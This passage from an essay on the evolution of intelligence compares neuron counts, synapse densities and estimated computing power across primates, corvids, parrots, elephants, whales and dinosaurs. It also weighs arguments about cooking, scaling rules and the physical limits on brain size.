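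*In the Light of Evolution* uses these energy requirements to explain why gorillas have large bodies and small brains. Apes spend much of their time feeding, and a raw diet may not provide enough energy for both a very large body and a very large brain. Cooking could have removed this limit. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham proposed that cooking with fire let human ancestors get more energy from food and eat it faster, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that the human brain may not have been able to evolve without cooking.

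The chapter estimates that the number of neurons rose from 62 billion in *Homo erectus* to 86 billion in modern humans, a 39% increase that would require about 144 more kilocalories a day. It credits cooking with supporting a "near doubling" over this period, but by its own estimates the near doubling came earlier, between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*. Cooking could explain that increase only if it began early enough.

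Alianda Cornélio and colleagues (2016) argue against the cooking hypothesis in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. In their version of the energy model, the number of neurons an ancestor could support depended much more on how efficiently it found food than on its body mass. They also found that brain volume in human ancestors increased steadily, with no change linked to evidence of fire, and that mice got no more usable energy from cooked meat than from raw. Early fires leave poor traces and mice are a limited guide to people, so these last two findings don't rule out a role for cooking. The model shows that better foraging could have supplied the energy for at least some of the brain's growth.

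Other evidence complicates the energy calculation. Pittella reports that humans have a faster metabolism than great apes, so our ancestors may have supported larger brains partly by using more energy overall. Pittella also cites measurements of the openings in the skull and neck bones that carry the brain's arteries. These measurements suggest that the brain's energy use varies independently of its number of neurons. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* treats metabolism as one of several processes that reinforced each other as brains grew. Such feedback seems more likely than a single dietary breakthrough. A slightly larger brain could help an animal find better food, which could then support further brain growth.

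### What the scaling rules mean for contingency

The primate scaling rule may have been nearly necessary for human-level intelligence. With the scaling exponent of other mammals, a non-primate would need a cortex of about 24 kg to have 16 billion cortical neurons, and about 12 kg to have even the lower human average of 10.2 billion. If human abilities depend on that many neurons, most mammalian lineages could not have reached them just by evolving larger brains, and would have needed to change how their brains grow.

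This change is unlikely to have evolved in early primates because of what it later allowed, since selection cannot favour a trait for benefits to distant descendants. Early primates were small, and the smallest living primates have about the same density of cortical neurons as other mammals of their size. The difference in neuron number becomes large only in large brains, which primates evolved much later. For human intelligence, then, the change looks like luck. It may have had some immediate benefit, such as faster signals, but probably a slight one in a tiny brain.

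The change that let primates gain cortical neurons without the neurons getting much larger may not have been very rare luck. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas found a similar change in the cerebellum of shrews and moles, where neurons also stay about the same size as their number increases. These animals' position in the family tree suggests that they evolved this separately from primates. So evolution can change the relationship between neuron size and number more than once, although among the six groups of mammals they compared, only primates had done it in the cortex.

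The efficient scaling rule also clearly wasn't enough to produce human-level intelligence. Primates split from rodents about 90 million years ago, and every primate in the samples follows the rule, yet only the human lineage reached that level. Even the brains of great apes never grew as human ancestors' brains did. For most primates, the benefits of a still larger brain presumably did not justify the extra energy it would have needed.

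This history fits contingency better than inevitability, because human intelligence seems to have needed at least two separate developments: a change in how the cortex grows and, much later, conditions that favoured an energy-hungry brain in one lineage. The first did not cause the second, but made it more likely to lead to human-level intelligence. A defender of inevitability can reply that primates were numerous and had existed for a long time, so one of them was likely to meet suitable conditions eventually. The scaling rules don't show how likely that was, since they describe what a larger brain would contain, not how often selection would favour one.

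## Crows and parrots: ape-like ability in small brains

Parrots and songbirds, like primates, evolved a way to gain neurons without a much heavier brain, and their neurons are even smaller and closer together. Songbirds include the corvids, a family of crows, ravens, rooks, jays and jackdaws. Corvids and parrots have brains of 25 g or less, but they do about as well as great apes on many tests. If these results hold up, abilities like an ape's can evolve without the layered cortex that human ancestors had.

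### How a small brain holds so many neurons

Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons with the isotropic fractionator and found that parrot and songbird brains have, on average, twice as many as primate brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of the mammalian cortex. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) gives 1.2 billion pallial neurons for the raven and 1.28 billion for the kea, a New Zealand parrot. A capuchin monkey has 1.1 billion neurons in its cortex, but its brain weighs 52 g, compared with about 15 g for a raven's.

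Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, counted neurons in one half of the forebrain in four birds of each of six species. Doubling their averages gives these totals:

| Bird | Mass of pallium | Neurons per mg | Neurons in pallium | Of these, in associative areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 4.2 g | 197,000 | 817 million | 660 million |
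| Carrion crow | 4.3 g | 156,000 | 672 million | 544 million |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 g | 135,000 | 604 million | 476 million |
| Ostrich | 15.0 g | 27,000 | 416 million | 248 million |
| Chicken | 0.9 g | 145,000 | 124 million | 91 million |
| Pigeon | 0.7 g | 118,000 | 80 million | 62 million |

At the density of human cortical grey matter, a rook's pallium would hold only 89 million neurons, about a ninth of what it has.

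Chickens and pigeons also have high neuron density, so density alone is not enough. Corvids have five or six times as much pallial tissue as these birds. In songbirds and parrots, as in primates, neuron density hardly falls as the pallium gets larger. The ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird, but its neurons are so sparse that it has fewer of them than a crow.

Flight may explain why bird neurons are so small. Extra weight is a serious disadvantage for a flying animal, and *Bird brains*, a commentary on this research, suggests that this led to light brains with small, crowded neurons. The flightless ostrich fits this idea, but chickens hardly fly and their neurons are dense. Bird neurons may also need little energy. Güntürkün and colleagues report that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much energy as a mammal's, but we can't assume the same of crows and parrots without measuring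 it.

Published figures conflict on what share of a bird's neurons are in the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues give 62% for parrots and 78% for songbirds. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives songbirds 0.98 pallial neurons for each one in the cerebellum, which would put at most half of their neurons in the pallium. The rook has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, and 817 million of them, about 55%, are in the pallium. That is closer to half than to 78%, but still far above the human 19%.

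### How the bird pallium differs from layered cortex

The neocortex of a mammal grows from the upper part of the embryo's pallium. In birds, the same part becomes the hyperpallium, a mostly visual area that makes up about a seventh of a crow's pallium. Most of the rest grows from the sides and underside of the embryonic pallium and has no direct counterpart in mammals. This region includes the mesopallium and the nidopallium, which Ströckens and colleagues treat as associative, meaning they combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or controlling movement.

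Stacho and colleagues used polarised light and tracing methods to follow nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls, and found layers and columns throughout the sensory areas of the pallium. The usual description of the bird pallium as clusters without layers or columns is therefore only partly right. The connections within each column resemble those in mammals, with some differences. For example, the layer that receives sensory signals gets much more feedback in birds.

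The areas most important for flexible behaviour, however, do consist of clusters. One of them, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), lies at the back of the nidopallium and serves much the same function as the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Both areas receive a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that helps an animal learn which actions succeed. Researchers have found neurons in the NCL that respond to abstract rules, to numbers of objects (including zero), and to something the bird is holding in memory. In crows, as in monkeys, activity during memory tasks comes in short bursts. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that the NCL and the prefrontal cortex evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium.

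The similarity has limits, because birds lack the connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area that mammals use to store and retrieve memories. Birds must have another way to do this that works well, since those that hide food have some of the best memories of any animal.

### Self-control, planning and tools

The cylinder task is a simple test of self-control. An animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi et al., 2016) found that ravens succeeded in 100% of trials, the same as chimpanzees, whose brains are about 26 times as large. Jackdaws did better than bonobos and gorillas, whose brains are 70 to 94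 times as large. Because ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100%, the test cannot show which of them has more self-control.

Parrots did badly on the same task. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, they succeeded in 45% of trials on average, compared with 96% for the three corvids. Orange-winged amazons had scored 50.8% in an earlier test. The species are different, so this is not a failed replication, but it challenges the view that neuron counts explain the corvids' success, because parrots have similar brain sizes and neuron densities and often match corvids on harder tests. Either the number of pallial neurons does not predict self-control, or the cylinder task is a poor measure of it. If the task is a poor measure, the ravens' perfect score is also less impressive.

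Ravens also seem to plan. In a 2017 experiment by Kabadayi and Osvath, ravens chose a tool or a token over a small immediate reward. The next day they used the tool, or traded the token, to get a larger reward. The simplest explanation is that they anticipated needing the item, but they could also have valued it because they had learned to associate it with food, without imagining the next day. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, note that researchers have recently reopened the question of whether any non-human animal imagines the future in this way, but do not think the sceptics have made a serious case.

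New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. In experiments, they have solved problems by using one tool to get another, while keeping track of tools and equipment that were out of sight.

Testing many abilities is more informative than observing one striking feat. Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave ravens a set of tests designed for primates. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial tasks. Two reviews, one covering eight kinds of ability and the other 28, also concluded that corvids and parrots are about as capable as non-human primates.

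*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that researchers have often tested each corvid species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows or food hiding in scrub jays. Combining these results could make the whole family look more generally intelligent than any one species is. This objection applies less to the raven tests, because one species took all of them.

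Pigeons can master hard tasks too, including telling some four-letter English words from misspelled ones. But they need many more trials than corvids and have more trouble applying what they learn to new material. They have about a tenth as many pallial neurons as corvids, so this difference is at least in the direction we would expect from neuron counts.

### The evidence that neuron counts predict ability

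Herculano-Houzel and others also apply the argument about cortical neurons to birds. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, corvids can match the abilities of primates with much larger brains because they have similar numbers of pallial neurons. The paper also cites an experiment in which carnivore species with larger brains tended to be better at opening a puzzle box. But brain size relative to body mass also predicted success, and brain size is only a stand-in for the number of neurons.

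AI Impacts tried to compare birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons. It chose four animals:

| | Bird | Primate |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where possible, removed details that would identify them as birds or primates. They then asked online workers to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour was. After excluding people who misunderstood the instructions, they analysed 77 responses. On balance, participants rated the two animals with more neurons above the two with fewer, and did not consistently favour birds or primates. Birds scored slightly higher on social behaviour, and primates on navigation and choice of shelter.

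Slate Star Codex took this to mean that bird brains do just as well as primate brains, "neuron for neuron". The survey is too weak to support that. The raters were not experts, and nobody had checked the method on species whose ranking is already known. The result also depended heavily on tool use. The macaw and the squirrel monkey scored more than 3.5 points higher there than the grey parrot and the owl monkey, because the researchers had found no reports of wild grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools. Captive grey parrots do use tools, so the lack of reports may partly reflect how little anyone has studied the species in the wild.

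The macaw and the squirrel monkey were matched on neurons in the whole brain. If about 62% of a parrot's neurons are in the pallium, the macaw has roughly 1.9 billion there. That is well above the 1.1 billion in a capuchin monkey's cortex, even though the capuchin has more neurons overall than the macaw. If pallial neurons are what matter, the macaw should have been rated clearly above the squirrel monkey, but the raters put them about level.

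Counts of associative neurons may be a better guide to intelligence than counts of all pallial neurons. Ströckens and colleagues found that, of three corvids, only the rook had significantly more pallial neurons than the ostrich. In the associative areas, all three had roughly twice as many neurons as the ostrich, or more, though the difference was not significant for the hooded crow's nidopallium. If crows are more inventive than ostriches, this would explain why. Nobody had tested ostriches in a laboratory, and the evidence that they are less inventive is that a collection of 2,608 reports of new behaviour in birds included none about ostriches.

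Güntürkün and colleagues compare neuron counts in crows and primates. The crows' associative areas have 476 to 660 million neurons, while the prefrontal region has about 136 million in a rhesus monkey, 230 million in a baboon and, by their estimate, fewer than 600 million in a chimpanzee. This comparison favours the birds because a chimpanzee has many associative neurons outside its prefrontal region, as the researchers acknowledge.

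The crow figures are probably too high as well. Ströckens and colleagues say that the figures include some sensory neurons, in areas that make up 7% of the nidopallium. The overcount could be much larger, because Güntürkün and colleagues describe the layered sensory system as more than half of the bird pallium. The hyperpallium is far too small to account for that much, so a large part of the sensory system must be in areas that the crow study counted as associative.

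### The dinosaur dispute and the case against neuron counts

The argument over neuron counts became public because of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023), Herculano-Houzel estimated brain mass from scans of fossil skulls. She then used the relation between brain mass and neuron number in living birds and reptiles to estimate how many neurons were in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium. Her estimate for *T. rex* was more than 2 billion, according to *T. rex the Tool Maker* (2024). ScienceAlert quotes her conclusion that such an animal would have had "macaque- or baboon-like cognition".

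Caspar and colleagues replied in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024) with much lower neuron counts, partly because they thought the brain had filled less of the skull. They also argued that such counts are a poor guide to cognition in extinct animals. A later reanalysis, in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, used data on 254 species of birds and reptiles. It showed that the count depends on whether *T. rex* had a brain like a bird's or a reptile's, and plausible values spanned orders of magnitude.

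Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, criticised both sides. They agreed that nobody can count a dinosaur's neurons reliably, but defended neuron counts in living birds and mammals as the "best available brain-based proxy" for cognitive performance. They also argued that warm-blooded animals' greater need for food would have favoured brains that can explore possibilities before acting.

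Caspar and colleagues pointed out in their December 2025 reply that most fossil groups that were probably warm-blooded show no great increase in brain size. The ceratosaurs, a group of predatory dinosaurs, kept small brains for about 150 million years.

Their objections to neuron counts matter more here, because they apply to living animals:

- Jensen and colleagues cited 16 articles in support of a close link between neuron counts and cognition, but none of the articles had used neuron counts directly. Most had used measures of brain size.
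- Caspar and colleagues knew of only one study that combined real counts with statistics that allow for species being related. It covered birds and found that neuron counts predict how often a species invents new ways of feeding, but relative measures were linked to this as well as absolute ones.
- If more neurons make an animal more capable, the effect should also appear within a species. It does in guppies bred for larger brains, but not in laboratory mice, and in humans it seems moderate and differs between the sexes.
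- Even in primates, the group that researchers have studied most, the evidence that raw neuron counts make an outstanding contribution remains ambiguous.

They also found that body mass accounts for about 90% of the variation in telencephalic neuron counts among primates, 88% among parrots and songbirds, and 60% among birds as a whole. They infer that some of the neurons serve the needs of a larger body. This may be true, but the correlation doesn't establish it, since larger animals may simply be able to feed more neurons. Body mass also poorly predicts the neuron count of the ostrich, which weighs about 200 times as much as a rook but has half as many pallial neurons.

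In 2024 they had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater cognitive ability. They withdrew this argument after the low neuron count for the minke whale.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts correlate with some abilities but object to treating them as decisive. The bird evidence supports this view. Neuron counts explain fairly well how a 15 g brain can compete with a monkey's and why crows learn faster than pigeons. But they do not explain why the parrots failed the cylinder task, and they make it surprising that ravens do as well as apes.

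### Similar abilities, different brains

A chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion cortical neurons, six times as many as a raven has in its pallium. If the two are equally capable, a sixfold difference in neurons makes almost no difference to ability. Humans average 10 to 16 billion, at most about twice the chimpanzee's number, yet have language, science and cities. No simple curve relating neurons to ability fits all three species. Perhaps the tests used to compare ravens with chimpanzees are too easy to reveal what the chimpanzee's extra neurons do. Otherwise, something besides the number of neurons must explain much of the human lead.

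Birds give much clearer evidence about brain architecture. They have evolved separately from mammals for more than 300 million years, and the part of a crow's brain most involved in reasoning has no layers. This counts against the idea that only a primate brain, or only a layered cortex, can support flexible problem-solving. A critic who attributes human intelligence to a special primate architecture therefore has to explain what that architecture adds beyond the abilities crows and apes share.

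Güntürkün and colleagues think that four features may be hard to replace, because clever birds and mammals both evolved them, though they call the list speculative: many associative neurons, an area like the prefrontal cortex, a dense dopamine supply to the associative areas, and the bursts of activity that support working memory. The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder told Nautilus that if the NCL and the prefrontal cortex represent information in the same way, there may be "one best neuronal solution" to a shared problem. Evolution may then have had more freedom in how to wire a brain than in what the wiring had to do.

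No bird has come close to human intelligence, and the number of neurons in bird brains may be part of the reason. At a rook's neuron density, a pallium would need to weigh about 83 g to hold 16.3 billion neurons, or 52 g to hold 10.2 billion. Either would be much smaller than a human cortex but more than ten times the size of a rook's pallium. Even very large birds have small brains. The dromornithids, extinct birds that weighed up to 600 kg, had brains of only 123 g, and if their neurons were as sparse as an ostrich's, they had far fewer than humans do. Nobody knows whether a bird could evolve a brain that large while keeping a crow's neuron density.

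The other great apes faced fewer obstacles to human-level intelligence than crows did, but they have not reached it either. They have hands, a layered cortex that follows the primate scaling rule, and several times as many cortical neurons as any crow.

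## Raw computing power across species and the limits on larger brains

Some writers estimate the computing speed of brains to compare animals with one another and with machines, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Neurons don't do arithmetic this way, so a brain's FLOP/s figure means the speed a computer would need to do what the brain does, given the right software. Among humans, elephants and minke whales, humans can rank first, second or last, depending on whether one counts neurons or synapses and whether one includes the cerebellum.

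### Converting neurons and synapses to FLOP/s

The quickest method multiplies the number of neurons by an assumed speed for each one. A more careful method counts signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike down its axon to its synapses, and each synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this with a few operations, so:

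FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average and each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and considers this range plausible. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

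The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose function engineers understand fairly well. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. Because he took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large, he arrived at 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina. The figure for the retina is also uncertain. Estimates based on newer artificial networks that predict how retinal cells fire range from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, according to Carlsmith, who gives such estimates less weight.

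Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reached much higher figures in 2008, when they asked what it would take to emulate a particular brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their estimates as 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour inside each neuron, and 10^25 if the emulation includes the cell's chemistry. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of this range comes from researchers asking different questions, since a computer could do everything a brain does without copying its chemistry.

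Physics sets a rough upper bound on the human brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the brain's power use at about 15 watts, enough to erase at most 5 × 10^21 bits per second. If the brain has to erase at least one bit to do the equivalent of one FLOP, it can't do the equivalent of more than 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

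### Three species at the same speed per neuron

For comparing species, most of this uncertainty cancels out, provided that every neuron gets the same speed. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the neuron counts from the earlier sections give:

| | Whole brain | Cortex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| African elephant | 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Minke whale | 5.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s |

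The elephant's figure for the whole brain is three times the human one, but its figure for the cortex is only a third of the human one. The whale has the lowest figure in both columns.

The speed of 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron is only an example, and probably a low one. Dividing Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by 86 billion neurons gives about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which would make every entry in the table 12 times as large without changing the ranking. The table therefore just restates the neuron counts in different units and isn't independent evidence about which animal has more processing power. Any new information has to come from differences between neurons.

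### Whether an elephant's neuron does as much as a human's

If every cubic millimetre of cortex has about the same number of synapses, the total depends on the volume of the cortex, regardless of how many neurons it contains. The elephant has more cortex than a human, so it could have more synapses.

Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, collected measurements from eight mammals and found an average of about 5 × 10^11 synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex, with no trend as the cortex gets larger. This is a weak test of whether density changes with cortex size, because the figures came from different laboratories and ranged from 2.7 × 10^11 in the cat to 11 × 10^11 in the dolphin. Even the mouse and the rat differed by a factor of 3.5.

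Two later studies avoided this problem by using one method on many species. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, examined two areas of cortex in 25 primates. Synapse density varied by a factor of only 1.9, although the largest brain was about 500 times as heavy as the smallest. Karl, Kim and colleagues, in *Invariance of Mitochondria and Synapses in the Primary Visual Cortex of Mammals*, then used electron microscopes to count synapses in the main visual area of 18 mammals, from mouse to elephant, and found that density varied by a factor of 1.5.

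The elephant studied had 732,506 synapses and 3,119 neurons per square millimetre of tissue section, compared with 672,542 and 7,258 in the human. The elephant's synapses were slightly denser, and it had about 2.5 times as many per neuron in the section. A flat section is more likely to cut through a long synapse than a short one, and the human synapses were a little longer (352 nanometres, compared with 310). After dividing by length to correct for this, the elephant's synapse density is about 24% higher than the human's.

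The comparison is based on one elephant, one human and one area of cortex. Synapse density can also vary between species. *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field* reports 0.67 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the human hippocampus, while most layers of the same region in mice and rats have about 2.5. But the relevant difference here is between humans and elephants, and the only direct measurement suggests it is small.

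The totals below assume 5 × 10^11 synapses per cubic centimetre in all three species. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* gives a similar density, 4.1 to 4.9 × 10^11, from detailed counts in several areas of the human cortex. The human grey matter volume is approximate because it comes from dividing 16.3 billion neurons by their density.

| | Cortical neurons | Cortical grey matter | Cortical synapses | Synapses per neuron |
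|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion | about 760 g | 3.7 × 10^14 | 23,000 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 1,431 g | 6.9 × 10^14 | 120,000 |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion | 1,137 g | 5.5 × 10^14 | 170,000 |

If each synapse receives one spike per second and each spike counts as one operation, a brain's synapse total equals its FLOP/s. The human now comes last, even with the cerebellum left out. Adjusting for differences in firing rate hardly changes this. Karbowski estimates that the average rate falls with cortical volume to the power of 0.15, so elephant neurons should fire about 9% less often than human ones. That lowers the elephant's total from 1.9 to 1.7 times the human figure.

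Counting synapses also changes the estimate of the cerebellum's computing power. Granule cells have only four or five inputs each, so there is little reason to assign them the same computing speed as cortical neurons. However, they also send signals to Purkinje cells, which receive about a million connections each. With at most one Purkinje cell for every 700 granule cells, a human cerebellum could have up to 10^14 of these synapses. An elephant's could have up to 3.6 × 10^14 if its Purkinje cells receive as many connections as ours. These are upper limits, but they are large enough that the small size of its neurons is not sufficient reason to dismiss the cerebellum.

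### Two reasons to doubt the synapse totals

Elephant synapses may do less work than human ones, as estimates of energy use suggest. If each neuron uses as much energy in elephants as in the rodents and primates that Herculano-Houzel compared, an elephant's cortex uses about a third as much energy as ours. It has 1.9 times as many synapses, so each would get less than a fifth of the energy of a human synapse. Because synapses account for most of the brain's energy use, the elephant's would have to be much weaker or less active. Karbowski expects synapses to be weaker on average in larger brains, where each neuron has more of them.

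But Karbowski also reports that energy use per cubic millimetre of cortex falls only slightly as brains get larger. By that rule, an elephant's cortex should use about 1.7 times as much energy as a human's. The two rules can't both be true of the elephant, because its neurons are much sparser than a human's. Measuring how much glucose an elephant's cortex uses would help decide between them.

McMurray (2021), in *The Elephant's Special Neurons*, explains that an elephant's pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, have a few long branches, while those of most mammals have many short ones. The total branch length per neuron is the same as in primates, so McMurray infers that both can process the same amount of information. In the mammals Karbowski reviewed, synapses are about equally spaced along the branches, so neurons with the same branch length should have roughly the same number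 of synapses. The elephant's cortex would then have only a third as many synapses as ours.

This is hard to reconcile with what Karl and colleagues saw under the microscope. But *Neuronal morphology in the African elephant (Loxodonta africana) neocortex* (2011) traced only 75 neurons from two elephants, and slicing tissue can remove the ends of long branches, which would make elephant neurons look smaller than they are. Other types of neuron may also account for some of the missing synapses.

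Two neurons with the same number of synapses can still differ in computing power. *Of mice and men* reports that human pyramidal neurons have many more branches than those of mice, and that inhibitory neurons make up 30% of the total in humans but 12% in mice. BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* describes a way to measure such differences directly. Researchers trained an artificial neural network to reproduce a single brain cell's output from its input, and treated cells that were harder to imitate as more powerful. They found that human cortical neurons could do surprisingly complex computations. Running the same test on elephant neurons would be more informative about the large-brain objection than another FLOP/s estimate.

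For now, the usual reply to the elephant objection depends on the neuron being the right unit. If synapses are a better measure, elephants may have more cortical processing power than humans as well as more neurons overall, and the large-brain objection still stands. Counting synapses does, however, widen the gap between humans and apes. By the usual count, humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, but at a constant density a cortex three times as large has three times as many synapses. Sherwood and colleagues found that humans had the most synapses per neuron of any primate in their sample, roughly as many as expected from brain size.

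### Information-processing capacity

The biologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth (2015) argue that four factors together best match intelligence among mammals: the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast axons carry signals. They treat these factors as determining a brain's general information-processing capacity.

Signals take less time to travel between neighbouring neurons when the neurons are packed more densely, because the distance is shorter. The typical distance is the cube root of the volume each neuron occupies. A human cortex has 21,450 neurons per milligram, or roughly per cubic millimetre, which puts them about 36 micrometres apart. The distance is 65 micrometres in an elephant and 75 in a minke whale. At equal axon speeds, a signal between neighbours takes nearly twice as long in an elephant as in a human, though thicker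 axons, or axons with more myelin (a fatty insulation), can make up some of the difference.

There is some evidence from people that communication between brain areas matters. Scientific American describes a 2009 brain-imaging study in which people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs, and another study, of 29 people, in which working memory was better when signals travelled quickly and directly between areas. Both results concern routes across the whole brain, so they are better evidence that communication matters in general than that packing density does.

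Information-processing capacity is hard to test because it has no agreed formula. Anyone who can choose how to weight each factor can usually find a combination that puts humans first. For example, dividing the number of neurons by the distance between them gives humans about five times the elephant's score. The same formula still puts apes well ahead of crows, but it roughly halves the gap because a rook's neurons are only 17 micrometres apart.

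Speed was also more important to the theory in 2005, when Roth and Dicke thought that humans had barely more cortical neurons than whales and elephants. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants, and the newest whale count is lower still. By these figures, humans rank first on neuron count alone. Adding speed may still be right, but the ranking of large mammals is no longer much reason to.

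### Wiring and delay

A larger brain needs proportionately more wiring to stay equally well connected. Karbowski estimates how likely one cortical neuron is to connect directly to another:

p = M / N

Here M stands for the synapses on a typical neuron, and N for all the neurons in the cortex.

1. A mouse has about 7,000 synapses per neuron and 10 million cortical neurons, so p is about 7 in 10,000.
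2. A human has about 30,000 synapses per neuron and 20 billion cortical neurons in Karbowski's figures, so p is about 1.5 in a million.
3. To be as densely connected as a mouse's cortex, a human cortex would need about 14 million synapses per neuron, over 450 times as many as it has.

Doubling the volume of the cortex reduces p, the share of other neurons that each neuron contacts directly, by about 16% in rodents and 41% in primates. The drop is larger in primates because their neurons are packed more densely, so the same increase in volume adds more of them.

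Brains partly get around this by dividing into areas, with many connections inside each area and a few long ones between them. Karbowski reports that a signal between two areas of cortex passes through only one other area on average, and that this hardly changes with brain size. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that much of the specialisation in large brains exists only to solve the wiring problem. If so, more distinct areas do not in themselves indicate greater intelligence.

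In axons without myelin, signal speed rises with the square root of diameter, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as thick, which uses about four times as much energy. Thicker axons also push neurons further apart, which increases the distance signals have to travel.

*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* models the brain's layout as a way to keep these delays short. The model predicts a constant density of synapses. This prediction and the observed fall in neuron density together imply that the number of neurons grows as brain volume to the power of 2/3. Doubling a brain's volume then adds about 59% more neurons, close to the 55% increase in non-primate cortex but well below the 89% in primates. Delay may explain the ordinary mammalian pattern, but evolution could depart from it, as it did in primates.

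### Energy, heat and noise

A brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power of about 0.85, while the body's rises with volume to the power of 0.75. A brain 100 times as large therefore uses 50 times as much energy, but a body 100 times as large uses only about 31 times as much. If brain and body grow in proportion, the brain takes a growing share of the animal's food. The capillaries that deliver the energy also take up space that could otherwise hold synapses.

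Heat seems to be a smaller problem than people once thought. Neural activity warms the brain by no more than a couple of degrees, because blood carries the heat away. Karbowski calculates that axons and dendrites would have to be at least ten times thinner before the cortex reached 43 to 44 °C, where permanent damage begins. Heat doesn't limit the size of the brain either, as long as blood flow and energy use keep following their present trends.

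Shrinking neurons makes their signals noisier. Neurons produce spikes by opening ion channels, tiny valves in the cell membrane that sometimes open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false spike. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

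This limits how thin an axon can be, but not how many neurons a brain can have. A rook packs about nine times as many neurons into a milligram as the human cortex does. At that density, 760 g of grey matter would hold about 150 billion neurons. Each would presumably have far fewer synapses, so such a brain might not be more intelligent, but living tissue can clearly hold more neurons than the human cortex does. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from larger brains and doubts that there is any hard limit, which fits the evidence better than a fixed maximum. Diminishing returns still count against an inevitability argument that assumes evolution would keep enlarging brains, because the drawbacks of a larger brain can outweigh its benefits long before physics prevents further growth.

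### Cannell's claim of a ceiling

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has argued in online discussions that evolution reached a limit on brain size. In Cannell's account, the brains of whales, elephants and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) each grew to between 100 and 200 billion neurons and then stopped. These lineages have very different bodies, so Cannell infers that the limit is general, perhaps because signals would take too long to cross a larger brain. The whale matters most to this argument because a blue whale's brain is only about 0.007% of its body mass. The animal could easily support a larger one, which suggests that more neurons would not have helped.

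Others in those discussions objected that there was no evidence that brain growth had stopped. Humans could evolve to be as large as gorillas over a few million years, they argued, and their brains might grow too. Another objection was that larger brains have lower neuron density, so a whale's neuron count can't be inferred from its brain's weight alone. Cannell replied by citing the count of 257 billion neurons for the elephant. That was a fair reply about elephants, but the whale figure still lacked a count to support it.

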